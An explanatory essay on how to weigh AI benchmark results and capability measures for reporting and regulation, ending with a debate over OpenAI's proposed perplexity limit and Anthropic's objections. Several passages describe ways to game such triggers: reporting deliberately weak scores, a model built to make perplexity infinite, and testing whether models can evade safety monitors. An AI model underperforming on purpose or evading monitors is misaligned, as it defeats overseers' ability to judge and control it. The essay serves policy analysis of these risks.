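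It helps to have two measures when judging whether progress is speeding up, because they can differ a good deal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of Epoch's index almost doubled in 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40%. Both measures support a headline that progress accelerated, but only Epoch's index supports one saying the pace nearly doubled.

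### When five scores count as one

A company that announces gains on five benchmarks seems to offer five pieces of evidence. But if one fault could have inflated all five scores, they may be worth little more than one. When *n* measurements have errors of similar size, and *r* is the average correlation between those errors, their average is about as reliable as this number of independent measurements:

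effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With unrelated errors, five scores count as five. If we assume a correlation of 0.8, they count as 1.2.

Tests are redundant when their errors are correlated. Correlated scores alone don't show redundancy, because two good tests should agree, since both track ability. Five programming tests, for example, would share errors if they all drew on the same public software projects and a model had memorised those projects. Training a model on one style of exercise can have the same effect, and so can using the same AI model to grade every test.

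Nobody publishes *r*, the correlation between the indicators' errors, so a reader has to estimate it by asking what could have raised all the scores at once. Ten news articles about one press release count as one measurement because they repeat the same source. A programming benchmark, a blind review by maintainers and a company's log of finished tasks have few weaknesses in common. If *r* is 0.2 for these three, they count as 2.1 measurements, nearly twice as many as the five similar benchmarks.

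### Discounting a headline result

Leaks and selective reporting should lower a reader's confidence in a record score, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much. A company announces that its new model beats the old one by six points on a benchmark. The reader wants to know whether the new model is really better at that kind of work. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the headline = odds before × (chance of the headline if the model is better ÷ chance of the headline if it is not)

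All the numbers in this example are assumed. The reader starts with even odds that the model is better. On a clean test, a better model would show such a lead 80% of the time, and one that is no better would show it 5% of the time by luck. There is also a 20% chance that leaked questions would produce the lead regardless of the model's ability. Finally, the company may have run five benchmarks, with independent luck on each, and published only the most flattering result.

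| What the reader allows for | Chance of the headline if better | Chance if no better | Odds that it is better | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 80% | 5% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Luck and leakage | 84% | 24% | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |
| Luck, leakage and selection | Almost 100% | 38% | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |

The 38% is the chance that a model that is no better would still produce the headline. It would fail to do so only if none of the five benchmarks showed a lucky lead (0.95⁵, or 77%) and no leak helped it (80%). Both happen 62% of the time, which leaves 38%.

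After these discounts, the headline raises the reader's estimate from 50% to 72% instead of 94%. One independent test is much stronger evidence than the original announcement. If an outsider repeats the test with new questions and finds the same lead, the odds rise another 16-fold, to about 42 to 1, or 98%.

A reader can discount the evidence and still think the model is probably better. New flagship models usually improve on their predecessors, so a reader might reasonably start at odds of 4 to 1 that this one does too. The discounted headline would then raise the odds to about 10 to 1, or 91%.

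The same calculation applies to headlines that progress has stalled. On a saturated benchmark, a better model might tie with the old one 90% of the time, and an equally good model 95% of the time. A tie would then lower the odds of improvement only from 4:1 to 3.8:1, or from 80% to 79%, which is too small a change to justify such a headline.

### Five checks for reporters

A reporter on a deadline can't estimate all these probabilities, but five questions cover most of the ground.

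- **Who ran the test?** A company that tests its own model also chooses the settings and decides whether to publish.
- **What were the setup and the cost?** The reporter needs to know the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the price per task.
- **How wide are the error bars?** For a percentage score from a single run, the margin of error is at most about 100/√*n* points, where *n* is the number of questions. That is 10 points for 100 questions and 5 points for 400.
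- **How old is the test?** Old questions have had more time to leak, and the top scores may already be close to the ceiling.
- **What does the axis measure?** A chart needs a unit and a labelled scale, and readers should know whether the scale starts at zero or is logarithmic.

MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects, shows why a benchmark's age matters. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. That rise closed about half of the remaining gap to the ceiling, although a gain of less than four points looks negligible.

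These checks can be tried on Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic reported the score itself. The model could use tools, so a reporter should ask which ones, what each question cost and how the model did without them. The exam has 2,500 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points, far too small to explain a rise from 8%. The questions date from early 2025, so some may have leaked. Even if leaks had added 17 points, as paraphrased questions did in the experiment on the small model Olmo 3, the rise would still be about 49 points. The axis is the percentage of exam questions answered correctly, a scale with no natural unit.

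Given these checks, a journalist can report that a model with tools answered about three-quarters of the questions on a very hard academic exam, and that models had improved enormously on it in under two years. The scores don't show that AI has three-quarters of an expert's ability or that it became nine times as capable.

### Elon Musk's chart without a vertical axis

In August 2026, Elon Musk posted a bar chart with the comment "AI is a supersonic tsunami". The bars grew much taller from July 2023 to July 2026, but the chart had no vertical axis to show what they measured. In *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, Novak (2026) asked Musk's chatbot, Grok, to explain the chart, and its answer referred only to "whatever the metric represents".

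Novak found a nearly identical chart that the investor Paul Graham had posted. Graham had suggested that it showed the revenue of a company he didn't name. Someone replying to Graham had added an arrow labelled "it's so over" near the low bars of late 2024, and Musk posted that version without credit. A partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital responded that many of his close friends and loved ones "don't understand this yet".

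The chart fails nearly every check. Nobody had said which company the figures came from, who compiled them or what the bars counted. Without a scale, the last bar could stand for $1 million or $1 billion. If the chart shows one firm's revenue, an investor may have chosen that firm because it grew so fast, while thousands of others grew more slowly. The chart is not evidence for or against Musk's view of how fast AI is advancing, though he may well be right. A reporter who wants to make that point has much better graphs to choose from.

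### Rankings and absolute scores

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that they drove progress anyway because model rankings remain reliable even when the scores are not.

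The main evidence comes from ImageNet, the photograph collection that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. Models that did better on ImageNet tended to do better on many other collections. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to match ImageNet only in size. They trained the important network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy, however, changes even between similar collections.

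Hardt's ImageNot result is a good reason to trust "model A beat model B" more than "model A scored 83%". But every model design in that experiment learned from the same data. Companies now train on different and mostly secret data, so one model's training data may include a test's questions while another's does not. The result therefore supports comparisons of methods under equal conditions more strongly than comparisons of commercial models.

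The choice of tests can also change how models rank. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that biased task selection can lead researchers to overemphasise some types of model and hold back others. For example, one model might score 80% in programming and 60% in law, while another scores 65% and 70%. The first has the higher average, at 70% against 67.5%. If the publisher adds a second law test with the same results, the second model leads with 68.3% against 66.7%.

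A ranking is enough for someone choosing between two products, but a regulator usually needs an absolute measure, because a ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is dangerous.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A journalist who misjudges a model can print a correction. An official has to weigh two errors with very different costs. A false alarm delays a harmless model and the good it would have done, while a missed danger lets a harmful one into use. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed danger, it makes sense to act when the probability of danger is above

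F / (F + M)

If a missed danger would cost $10 billion and a needless outside audit would cost $10 million, an official should order the audit whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1%. If a needless six-month delay would cost $1 billion, the threshold for a delay is about 9%. A test result that suggests a 2% chance of danger would justify the audit but not the delay.

The right weight for an indicator also depends on what an official plans to do with it. A noisy benchmark may be good enough to justify a request for information but too weak to justify a ban. Nobody knows M, and people whose estimates of it differ by a factor of a hundred can draw opposite conclusions from the same test result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, while those that wait for proof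 may leave society exposed.

Tests of dangerous abilities can understate or overstate the danger. A weak harness or a small budget can make a dangerous model look safe. A multiple-choice biology quiz can raise a false alarm, because knowing an answer is easier than carrying out the laboratory work. When missing a danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, officials should insist on tests that give the model every reasonable advantage, and should not treat a low score from a weak setup as evidence of safety.

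### Official guidance on evaluation

Governments rely on benchmarks despite these problems. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed critiques of AI benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 for the European Commission, note that benchmarks also featured in two American policies, the AI executive order revoked in January 2025 and the AI Diffusion Framework. Their review, written partly for policymakers and algorithm auditors, identifies misaligned incentives and gaming among the recurring faults. An official who follows it would treat benchmarks themselves as needing an audit.

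The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more practical instructions in its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. It asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools, involve assessors who did not build the system, and record how far results apply beyond the test conditions. These requests closely match the checks for reporters. None of this guidance gives a number at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

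### Why a trigger invites gaming

A useful indicator can become unreliable once a law attaches consequences to it, because developers then have a reason to change the number without changing what it was supposed to measure. This is known as Goodhart's law.

Developers already game benchmarks, because beating the best previous score has become what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), borrowing a phrase from Hardt, calls the "iron rule" for justifying a new method. They usually want their models to look strong to attract customers. A legal limit based on benchmark scores would give developers who want to stay below it a reason to make their models look weak, which would be easy with many current tests. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on its settings, and a developer could truthfully report the lowest figure.

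A trigger can also fail when nobody games it, as compute thresholds do when training becomes more efficient. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a different trigger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal measurements of perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For each token in a passage, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Then

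log-perplexity = − average of ln(probability)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Its perplexity, e^0.69, would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both mean better prediction. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss" and measure it after pre-training, before developers train the model to reason at length or behave as an assistant.

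Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, so perplexity could give developers a shared measure of general intelligence. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

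Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

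Perplexity has advantages over a benchmark. It needs no answer key, and developers can measure it before they have a finished product to test. It also captures improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that it is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

### Kaplan's objections

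Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and explained why loss makes a poor limit. His most telling evidence uses OpenAI's models. The table gives the figures Faisal reports, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
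| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards successful answers. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show a similar pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't set a maximum.

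Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. Someone who followed only perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Perplexity has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so the same observer might now think progress has suddenly restarted.

A limit could also change what labs do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises Anthropic's worry that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own problems in keeping models aligned with human intentions. Labs could also use the wait to find better training methods, then improve their models quickly once the limit rose.

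Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of open-weight models' progress would continue under a limit that held perplexity fixed. He measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts each model's index score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued under that limit.

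If the same holds for the leading labs, a limit could at most halve the pace. Ivanov isn't sure it does. The slowdown might also be smaller, because labs would move people and chips into training that the limit doesn't cover. Halving the pace could still be worthwhile for anyone who thinks safety research needs time.

### Comparing and verifying perplexity

Labs can't yet compare their loss figures. Faisal relays Kaplan's warning that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. In an invented example, two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. One splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, for a loss of 0.92 per token, and the other into 1,700, for a loss of 0.71.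 A rule against loss below 0.80 per token would stop only the second model.

Labs that use different tokens could make their losses comparable by agreeing on a shared passage and dividing the total loss by its number of characters. Ivanov adjusted his figures for differences in tokens and got much the same result with web pages, code and other text.

Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its measured perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An inspector would spot this crude trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover consider a perplexity limit better than nothing but worse than other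 ways of slowing development, though it could be part of a good system.

Kaplan's figures show that a limit on perplexity alone would fail. They are a much weaker objection to Pachocki's proposal, which also included other measurements, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki himself had listed progress outside pre-training as a difficulty. Instead of a single cap on loss, Kaplan wants three measures: a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index; direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score would have caught o3, but it depends on benchmarks that saturate and whose questions leak, and a lab could lower the score by testing with a poor harness.

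The two companies' ideas would work better combined. A rule that applied to any model with a loss below 0.88 or an index score above 145 would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3, and a lab would have to game two very different measures to escape it. The combined rule would also raise more false alarms. If each measure wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, the combined rule flags 19%. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to an audit, but not if it leads to a long delay.

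Such a rule would also need someone outside the labs to take the measurements, since the public often can't use the most capable models. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies, which would partly fill the gap Altman and Brockman left.
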